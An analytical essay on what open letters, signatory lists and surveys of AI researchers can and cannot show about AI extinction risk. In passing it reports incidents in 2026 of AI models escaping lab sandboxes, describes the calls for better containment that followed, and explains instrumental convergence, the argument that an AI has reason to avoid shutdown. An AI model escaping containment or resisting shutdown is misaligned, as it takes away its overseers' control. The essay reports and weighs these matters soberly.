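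The letter had about 400 signatories on the first day and 499 by 19 October. They are listed alphabetically, so Bengio comes between a professor at New York University and one at Cambridge. Many are security researchers, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University. Their field includes how to keep a program inside a sandbox. Of the general letters, this one best matches the signatories' expertise to the question. David Lie of the University of Toronto says in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that he and others drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and security. Nearly 70 signatories, or about one in six, were Canadian. That is more than Canada's share of the world's computer scientists, so the letter probably spread partly through the drafters' contacts.

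The extinction statement warned of an event that has never happened and, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted, did not identify who should act. In 2026 the scientists could point to break-ins that the companies themselves had admitted, and could ask for measures that would have prevented some of them. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an earlier open letter, had already proposed limits on computing power, a shared safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance, but it had no incidents to cite.

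The October scientists never mention extinction, and they acknowledge that readers may see the break-ins as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A security professor who thinks AI extinction risk is nonsense could comfortably sign, so the list is good evidence that testing has been careless but almost no evidence of how many scientists fear human extinction.

### LeCun and the European Commission

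LeCun's reported reason for not signing, that the incidents were engineering failures, is close to the drafters' own alternative reading. In an interview published on 1 October, twelve days before the letter, he called the incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Someone who believes that ought to welcome better sandboxes, so he may have had another reason not to sign. He may have objected to an international body or to the other signatories, or nobody may have asked him. He did say that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push".

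The strongest disagreement with the remedy came from people more alarmed than the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* had argued that computer security will probably take years to become strong enough to contain AI, while the models improve much faster, so escapes may multiply unless developers deliberately slow down. Airgapping partly answers this, because a disconnected model has far fewer ways to escape, but it also makes the model much less useful, so companies will be tempted to reconnect it.

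The European Commission did not reply to the letter directly either. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, had told Reuters the Friday before that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* she called the incidents "very serious" and said that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The day after the letter, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on how the Act would fare.

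The Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission, which covers part of what the scientists wanted. But Soares found legal experts who questioned how far its powers extend, and the scientists wanted a worldwide record that everyone could eventually read. A confidential report in Brussels would do little for a hospital in Brazil that an escaped model might attack. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, came closer to the scientists' request by suggesting an international "technology stability board" two weeks before the letter, but it was only an idea.

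### What Prince Harry adds and costs

Hinton's opinion of the danger carries the same weight whether or not a prince also signs. The drawback of a broad list is how reporters and critics present it. Bloomberg's headline about the superintelligence statement named Prince Harry before Hinton, just as reporters in 2015 named Musk before the AI professors. People who want to mock a list will also quote its least serious name.

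Organisers accept this drawback to reach politicians. A legislator can support something that both Bannon and Rice have signed without seeming to join the other side. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 goes further, with backers such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These groups have members who vote, but a group's logo on a web page doesn't prove that anyone consulted them.

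Yet politicians still seem to cite scientists when they argue for the most drastic measures. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a ban on superintelligence, close to what the 2025 statement asked for. She asked how many more of the "engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies" needed to give warnings before Congress acted. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton. Neither is quoted mentioning the 134,000 members of the public, the broadcasters or the prince. Two politicians who were already convinced are a small sample, but their quotations give little sign that a broad range of signatories had replaced scientific authority.

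A broad list of signatories is most useful when the request is about who should decide, and a narrow one when the claim is technical. For example, Fry's and Beck's signatures would not have strengthened a letter about sandboxes.

### The same names again

Hinton and Bengio signed the Beijing and Venice statements, the red lines call, the superintelligence statement and the October letter. By 2025 BetaKit was writing that they had joined "yet another open letter". Their first signatures on an extinction warning were news because many people had not known they were worried. A sixth or seventh signature adds almost no information, and readers learn something only from names they have not seen before.

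Repeated deadlines can also lose their force. In September 2025 the red lines signatories urged governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". A year later Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published a paper warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026) reported it under almost the same phrase, in *The window for action may close*. Both warnings may be right, since a window can take years to close, but a minister who hears one every autumn will be tempted to wait for the next.

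Another problem is that the requests vary widely in strength. Within thirteen months the two men backed binding red lines, a prohibition on superintelligence, and a body to record containment failures. These requests are compatible, but a government that wanted to do little could adopt the mildest and claim to have followed the scientists' advice.

There is no good measurement of whether the letters lose effect. According to The Decoder, even the pause letter, the most famous of them, had no impact on the industry's pace. The staff letter seems to have done better. Less than seven weeks after it appeared, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the idea. The break-ins that summer probably did more than any letter, but the staff letter may deserve some credit, at least for the phrase, because its signatories were people the executives have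 to keep.

By November some organisers had turned from governments to a single company. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed what they called the "misanthropic statement", accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of weakening its own safety pledges. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) lists the Turing laureate Judea Pearl among them, and ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) adds the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of the rival company xAI. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment.

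Pinker has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe people out, but he could sign because the text presents the danger as Anthropic's own claim. Signatories only have to think that the company's conduct is inconsistent with that claim. They made the text public the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when investors were deciding whether to invest.

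## What a list of names can refute and what it cannot prove

However an organiser chooses the signatories, people use the names in two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is a refutation:

1. Critics claim that no serious AI researcher thinks AI could cause human extinction.
2. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are serious AI researchers.
3. Both think AI could cause human extinction.
4. So the critics' claim is false.

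The other is an attempted proof:

1. Many eminent people have signed a warning about extinction.
2. So AI researchers in general agree that the risk is real.
3. So the risk is real.

A list of signatures can refute the claim that no serious scientist fears extinction from AI, and a few names are enough because one counterexample disproves it. The signatures have to be genuine and the signatories have to mean what they signed, but Hinton and Bengio have explained their fears in so many interviews that neither condition is in doubt. The refutation doesn't need any other names, though they make it more secure.

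Without more evidence, a list of signatures can't show what AI researchers in general think, because it leaves out those who refused to sign or never heard of the letter. Even if all AI researchers agreed, they could still be wrong, especially about machines that nobody has built. Whether they are the right experts to ask is a separate question.

Despite the signatures, critics can still maintain that no serious researcher fears extinction from AI if they decide that anyone who does is not serious. But that makes their claim true by definition and uninformative about AI. They could more sensibly claim that few serious researchers fear it, which a short list of names can't refute because it is a claim about proportions. Much of the quarrel since 2015 has been between people who said "none" but meant "few" and people who took "none" literally.

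### Scott Alexander's list

In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, posted in May 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described how the critics' claim had changed. When he first took an interest in about 2007, people told him to come back when anyone believed in AI risk "besides random Internet crackpots". After Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates spoke up, critics said that no "real experts in the field" believed it. *Popular Science* had written that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, "now or in the future". Ramez Naam, a novelist who had worked at Microsoft, asked what "actual AI researchers" thought in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Alexander complained that Naam had quoted only sceptics.

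So he made a counter-list of 12 people, including Alan Turing and Irving Good, who had both died. He wanted only prestigious AI researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a singularity in the near future. One was David McAllester, who had told a newspaper that self-improving machines would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". McAllester had also led the discussion of long-term control at the AAAI's 2009 meeting, whose report expressed doubt that such a scenario would happen. The report therefore did not reflect the view of everyone at the meeting.

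The list is a good refutation but much weaker evidence that these people feared extinction, because Alexander's criteria admitted anyone who expected a singularity, whether or not they feared it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought intelligent robots would be humanity's evolutionary heirs and was happy about it. Richard Sutton expected that superintelligent machines would "not be under our control", but eight years later he refused to sign the pause letter and was angry about the extinction statement. Alexander compiled the list from quotations, so nobody on it had agreed to be there.

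Alexander himself worried that lists would lead readers to imagine two hostile camps. As far as he could tell, both sides wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban. He quoted Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it".

The Future of Life Institute was less careful. Within days, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) recommended the post on the Institute's website as a comprehensive review of prominent researchers' opinions. The post was a list of people chosen because they held one kind of opinion, followed by a fair discussion of a few who didn't.

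### From "a handful of doomers" to "establishing the risk"

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety used its list of signatures both to refute one claim and to support another. Dan Hendrycks told The New York Times that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and the more than 350 signatures support him. In the same week, his organisation's press release went further, describing the signatories as a historic coalition that was "establishing the risk of extinction" from AI as a problem of the highest importance.

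To establish something as a problem can just mean getting people to treat it as one, and the statement did that. But a reader could easily take that phrase to mean that the experts had settled the matter. The headline makes this reading more likely because it puts the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the signatories had compared only the priority of reducing it.

People who later cite the statement can claim even more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty to halt the most advanced AI research. They write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. They then list the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed the extinction statement, Bengio's estimate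 of 20 per cent, and a survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome.

They cite a separate source for the consensus, so their case doesn't rest on the signatures alone. But the survey figure means that 62 per cent of respondents put the chance below one in ten, which is odd evidence for a consensus, and their own introduction says that "experts differ". A consensus that the threat deserves attention is plausible, but showing a consensus that it justifies halting research would take evidence other than the signatures of hundreds of eminent people.

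Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, made a more modest claim with a much shorter list. In 2026 it published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the sample isn't representative, since it recruited through its own contacts and safety staff are over-represented. Twelve interviews are enough to show that people inside the laboratories are frightened, which is all Palisade used them to show.

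### A hundred names out of ten thousand

A list of names reveals little about a whole field. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers could sign a letter about extinction and 500 of them, or 5 per cent, are worried. Some of the 500 never hear about the letter, some dislike its wording and some don't want the publicity. If one in five of the 500 signs, the organisers get 100 names.

Now suppose that half of the 10,000 are worried, but only one in fifty of those 5,000 signs. The organisers again get 100 names. A reader can't tell from the list whether worry is rare or common without knowing what share of worried people sign, and nobody knows that. It depends on how many people the organisers emailed, how much signing might harm a career, and whether the text contains a demand that puts people off. The 100 names prove only that at least 1 per cent of the researchers were willing to sign.

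The step from agreement to truth has a similar weakness. Imagine that each signatory estimates the danger and gets it somewhat wrong. If their errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the average of 100 estimates is much better than a single one. If the signatories share their errors, averaging helps much less. Statisticians work out how many independent estimates a group is worth with the formula

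n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. The hundred names then carry about as much information as three strangers who had thought about it separately. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because at that correlation even a million signatories would be worth no more than 3.3.

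The correlation of 0.3 is also invented. At a correlation of 0.05, the same list would be equivalent to about 17 independent judgements, and nobody has measured the real figure. The formula is also meant for averages of estimates, so it fits signatures only loosely. But the correlation is probably well above zero, because many signatories trained in the same laboratories and read the same essays, and some signed after seeing who else had.

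Chatbots are an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the probabilities that 241 AI models gave. These averaged 10.2 per cent, and nine in ten fell between 3.5 and 15.8. Such similar answers would be impressive from 241 people who had reached them independently. But companies train these models on much the same text, including articles that quote Hinton's 10 per cent, so the models are presumably mostly repeating a few common sources.

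A list of 100 researchers who fear AI extinction refutes the claim that no researchers do, even if the signatories share errors or all got their fear from Hinton.

### Etzioni's poll of 2016

To learn what share of researchers are worried, you have to ask many of them, including those who would never sign a letter. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried this in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and distinguished work in AI. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it.

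Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied, which is a high rate for such a poll. None expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 in more than 25 years, and 20 never. Etzioni published the result under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had never asked about a threat to humanity. He had assumed that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon and so no threat, which they said would also be a reason to ignore climate change. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. They added that the headline could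 just as easily have been "75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable".

They were right about the question but slightly too generous to the survey they preferred, in which Bostrom and a colleague approached the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

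Etzioni answered that November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three of them agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data.

### AI Impacts' four surveys

The best data come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed authors from the main AI conferences and journals four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

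| Survey | Respondents | Share of those invited who replied | Outcome in the question | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% |

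The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents above it and half below, so it does not show how widely they disagreed. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* notes that the middle nine-tenths of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. A minority of very worried people pulled the mean up to 16.2 per cent.

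When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* came out in 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to such headlines. They were wrong partly because the question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose power.

The median's jump from 5 to 10 per cent in the latest round may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people answer such questions in round numbers. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10 per cent in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

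Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the new survey, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 who answered, or roughly 760 published AI researchers, put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher. Their names are not public, but their answers are better evidence than most of the letters against the claim that only "a handful of doomers" are worried.

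The trouble is that the other 90 per cent didn't reply. If all of them thought the danger negligible, only about 4 per cent of those invited would be as worried as the 760. That is an extreme case, but researchers who have thought about AI risk may well be keener to fill in a long questionnaire on the future of AI. AI Impacts checked in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show what the people who stayed silent think. AI Impacts also thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

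### Wording and sampling

The wording of a question can change the answer a lot. In the latest survey, respondents as a group gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, they gave 2098. An occupation is made of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts doesn't claim to know the full reason. Forecasters whose answers can shift this much with the wording may not have a very precise idea of the chance of extinction either. But wording made less difference there. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that four different questions about outcomes like extinction got similar answers.

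Readers also have to check what a survey counts as a disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a bad cyberattack could cause that loss without killing anyone. The finding is therefore less alarming than it sounds when set beside the AI Impacts results.

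Who answers matters at least as much. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions another survey that got a median of 2 per cent on a similar question. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come. People who sign an open letter have also chosen to take part.

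For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. The respondents also included some of his LinkedIn contacts and people from an AI safety fellowship, so the sample is small and not random. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who holds both views could sign the extinction statement and still complain about doomers without being inconsistent.

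Field also found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. The least concerned people tended to know least about such ideas. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them, and a single survey can't show which.

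In 2025 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the largest sample so far. The team thought a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate with extreme promises and threats, and wanted to know whether those voices spoke for researchers. So it asked about attitudes to a range of issues, while most earlier surveys had asked for predictions. This is the right test of a letter headed by Hinton's name, because his fame makes it easy to forget the thousands of researchers nobody interviews.

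In the newest poll, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 authors of AI papers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

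The evidence shows that more than a few serious researchers are worried. Among those who answer surveys, about half now see at least a one in ten chance of extinction or permanent loss of power. Their estimates are spread across almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, so the surveys don't show that the field agrees. Surveys are better evidence than the lists of what researchers think, but even a perfect survey would only measure their opinions.

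### Counter-lists

People who think the worry is nonsense can collect signatures too. In July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, the British Computer Society, a professional body for computing, released an open letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". More than 1,370 people, including business founders, chief executives and academics, signed its declaration that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity".

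The Society's letter had about four times as many signatures as the Center for AI Safety's statement, but it shows only that plenty of respectable people disagreed. That would refute a claim that every expert was alarmed. The letter is also a weaker denial than it seems. The signatories wrote that AI would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". Hinton could agree with that, since he worries that we will get those decisions wrong.

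Opponents of climate policy have used the method on a far larger scale. In 1998 Arthur Robinson, a chemist with a small private institute in Oregon, began circulating the Oregon Petition, which opposes the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and denies that there is convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. It was open to anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject, including engineers and doctors, and more than 31,000 Americans eventually signed. The organisers counted 39 climatologists among them. Pranksters added the name of one of the Spice Girls, just as others later added Ja Rule's to the pause letter.

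The Oregon Petition has more names than any list of AI experts, yet surveys of climate scientists have repeatedly found that well over 90 per cent think people are warming the planet. Both can be true because millions of Americans have science degrees, and the petition's 31,000 signatories are a fraction of 1 per cent of them. This is a real case of the invented example above. A supporter of the AI letters who is impressed by hundreds of professors has reason to ask why the petition's 31,000 signatures aren't more impressive.

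The best reply to such petitions was a parody. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, which promotes the idea that an intelligent designer shaped living things, began publishing a list of scientists who doubted Darwin's theory. Two years later the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, started a list of scientists who accept it, open only to people named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban. Project Steve opened with 220 names and later passed 1,400, including Stephen Hawking's. About 1 per cent of Americans have one of these names, so the first 220 signatures suggest that something like 22,000 scientists would have signed a list open to everyone.

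Project Steve, a parody petition signed by scientists named Steve who support evolution, works because a person's name has nothing to do with their opinion of evolution. Early invitations to the AI letters depended largely on fame, employer and friendship with the organisers, which may have a lot to do with a person's opinion of AI. Project Steve still gives only a rough number of supporters, because nobody counted the Steves who declined. An organiser who wanted to know what AI researchers think could write to every conference author called David, publish the replies, and report how many said no.

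## When an appeal to authority is a fair argument

Someone who accepts that the signatures are genuine and the survey figures accurate could still ask why a researcher's belief should count as a reason for anyone else. Logic textbooks traditionally class the appeal to authority, which supports a claim by citing who believes it, as a fallacy.

One objection is that if Geoffrey Hinton has good reasons to fear extinction, he should state them so that people can judge them on their merits, and if he has none, his name can't make up for the lack. His name is even less useful if he is famous for something other than forecasting. Johannes Gutenberg's knowledge of movable type would not have helped him foresee the Reformation, and Hinton's prizes were not for forecasting.

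The objection assumes that everyone can judge the reasons. A patient looking at her own scan usually can't tell whether it justifies surgery. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Goldman pointed out that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking the expert has good ones. The patient may know that her surgeon has read thousands of scans and that his patients usually recover. Neither fact is about her scan, but together they make his advice good evidence. A person's name can therefore be a reason if that person was in a position to find out the truth.

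The complaint that Hinton's Turing Award is irrelevant to extinction is fair, but it only takes away a reason to believe in the danger, without giving any reason to disbelieve in it. The philosopher John Pollock gave the example of an object that looks red. If you learn that a red light is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, but it may still be red.

### Walton's six questions

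Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, used Pollock's example in a theory of when to listen to experts. Douglas Walton was a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday arguments. In his view, people have to rely on expert opinion and can go badly wrong with it, so they should accept it provisionally and ask questions. If nobody can answer a question, the argument lapses until somebody does, and each good answer makes it stronger. He settled on six basic questions:

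1. Expertise: how credible is the person as an expert?
2. Field: is the person an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
3. Opinion: what exactly did the person assert?
4. Trustworthiness: is the person reliable?
5. Consistency: do other experts agree?
6. Backup evidence: what evidence does the person have?

Walton thought people needed the critical questions because experts' prestige makes others reluctant to challenge them. A clever speaker can exploit this by making anyone who doubts the expert look presumptuous, which is a real danger when two Turing laureates head a list of signatories.

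Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why anyone should treat an expert's judgement as evidence at all. He had earlier cited studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replied that Mizrahi was attacking the bare form "an expert says so, therefore it is true", which leaves out the other questions a listener should ask. That is a good reply for surgeons, who soon find out whether they were right, but it is less convincing for forecasts about machines that nobody has built.

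The extinction statement does well on expertise. Walton complains that people who appeal to experts often don't name them, but the Center for AI Safety published the signatories' names and listed the AI scientists separately from the other notable figures. Most of those scientists are credible experts on AI by any ordinary standard.

To judge trustworthiness, Walton asks whether the expert is honest, unbiased and conscientious. Even some critics accept that the signatories were honest. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who thought the statement would help the AI industry, wrote in Undark that he believed most of them were "genuinely concerned". It is harder to say whether they were unbiased, because several run AI companies. Bruce Schneier was not very conscientious when he signed, because he misread the sentence.

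The signatories asserted that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) found even this ambiguous, since "extinction from AI" suggests a machine acting on its own, while they thought people using AI recklessly or maliciously were a more likely and earlier danger. They added that if the signatories thought existing systems might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Nobody did, so the signatories presumably meant something less immediate. By this test, people can therefore cite the statement to show that many experts want the danger taken seriously, but not that experts think extinction likely, which the signatories did not assert.

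The statement fails on consistency, since researchers' estimates of the risk run from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Its 22 words include no evidence, so a reader has to check what the signatories have written elsewhere to see whether they have any. The hardest question is whether they are experts in the right field, partly because the usual ways of checking an expert don't work here.

### Goldman's ways of choosing between rivals

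When experts disagree, a layperson has to choose between them or suspend judgement. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the rival experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' opinions of the rivals' competence (including degrees and prizes), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the same prize, so prizes don't help much. Numbers help only under a condition that Goldman states in terms of probability. Suppose that one expert, X, believes a claim and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if

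Given that X believes the claim, Y is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

A guru's devoted follower is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right, so a thousand such followers add no evidence. But Y can meet the condition without separate evidence if he listens to X's reasons, looks hard for flaws and agrees only if he finds none. Yoshua Bengio's search in 2023 for reasons not to worry is the kind of checking one would hope for from Y. An employee who signed because his chief executive had signed would be closer to the follower.

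Goldman thinks a novice who can't judge the arguments directly can still notice whether one side keeps answering objections that the other leaves unanswered. He warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. In the debate over AI extinction risk, both sides still answer each other's objections, so this test is little help.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence, and he explains how a novice can check them. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. After enough correct predictions, even people who know no astronomy can tell that astronomers have expertise.

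People can't learn whether to trust an extinction forecast by seeing how it turns out. If the disaster happens, nobody will be left to check, and if it doesn't, that won't prove that someone who put the chance at 10 per cent was wrong. Outsiders can check at most a person's record on related forecasts, and Hinton's is mixed.

### Who is the expert on a machine nobody has built?

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Evaluating Claims to Expertise* includes the question of whether a field has any experts at all, which is missing from Walton's six. Goldman's answer would depend on what "expert" means. In his strong sense, an expert knows many of the true answers to a field's main questions. Nobody can yet identify such a person for superintelligence.

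In his weak sense, an expert only has to know the existing evidence and arguments and what the leading researchers think of them. Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom qualify, and so would a sceptic who had read their work carefully. If Field's small survey is a guide, many AI researchers do not, since most of his respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence".

Fisher and Severini think technical knowledge is often the wrong kind for judging how much AI will change society. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect profound change, with "skeptics", who don't, and set aside whether the change would be good or bad. Their argument still bears on extinction, because a technology that changes little is unlikely to cause it. The two camps, they say, disagree about whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent (and whether we could tell), how far ahead anyone can predict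 technology, and whether progress will keep accelerating or slow down. They hold that science can't prove any of the answers, and that people rely on metaphors and beliefs about history instead.

Fisher and Severini's best example is a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, who studies growth trends and whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil saw exponential growth where Modis saw S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so more data on the past can't settle which of them is right about the future. Modis's preference for S-curves didn't make him a reliable forecaster. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and rising.

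Fisher and Severini suspect that surveys of AI researchers are less independent of Kurzweil than they look. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys instead, but some of the researchers surveyed had probably absorbed Kurzweil's ideas. Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should also listen to philosophers, political theorists and historians of technology.

This argument is persuasive about forecasts for the middle of the century, but much less so about the next model or two. A historian of the steam engine can't say whether a network trained by reward will learn to get round its instructions, or whether its developers would notice. Fisher and Severini accept that debates about immediate policy depend on technical knowledge. If dangerous systems are close, more of the argument about them is technical, and the judgment of the people who build them is better evidence.

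The case for listening to the people who build a technology is that they see its failures early. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. They based their warning on damage they had found when they examined rubber seals from earlier flights. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

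Goldman makes a similar point about eyewitnesses. A juror who knows nothing about a crime can still check whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. On whether companies can contain AI models that break out of tests, the word of AI company staff who dealt with such models in 2026 counts for more than a historian's. But a witness is only good evidence for what he saw, and nobody has seen a machine try to wipe out humanity. The people who signed in May 2023 had not seen the breakouts either.

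Builders' ability to see problems early can also be a reason for calm. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks such dangers will not be sudden, so people will see them coming and have time to change course, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023). He may be right, but somebody would still have to act on the builders' warnings, and nobody did before the *Challenger* disaster.

### Arguments in place of names

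Some critics addressed the letters' claims and paid little attention to who had signed. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were all risks, but not in the way the pause letter's drafters implied.

A year later, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticized speculation that passes for measurement once somebody puts a number on it. It accepted that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk it may be too late, but argued that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, for example. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a physicist can calculate some risks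 from a well-tested theory. For AI extinction there are no past cases and no such theory, so an estimate is a personal judgement, however famous the person making it.

A number can still be useful, because people can use it to express how worried they are more clearly than by saying "quite worried". Governments can't avoid the issue by refusing to estimate, since doing nothing amounts to acting as if the chance were very small. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this doesn't make the numbers reliable.

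In a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Andrew Ng admitted that he couldn't see how AI would kill everyone. He nevertheless felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and arranged to talk to several people who might explain it.

That October, Ng reported these conversations in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some people feared that a criminal would use AI to make a biological weapon, and others that an AI system might accidentally drive people extinct, as people have done to other species. Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific", and thought they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that our radio signals won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

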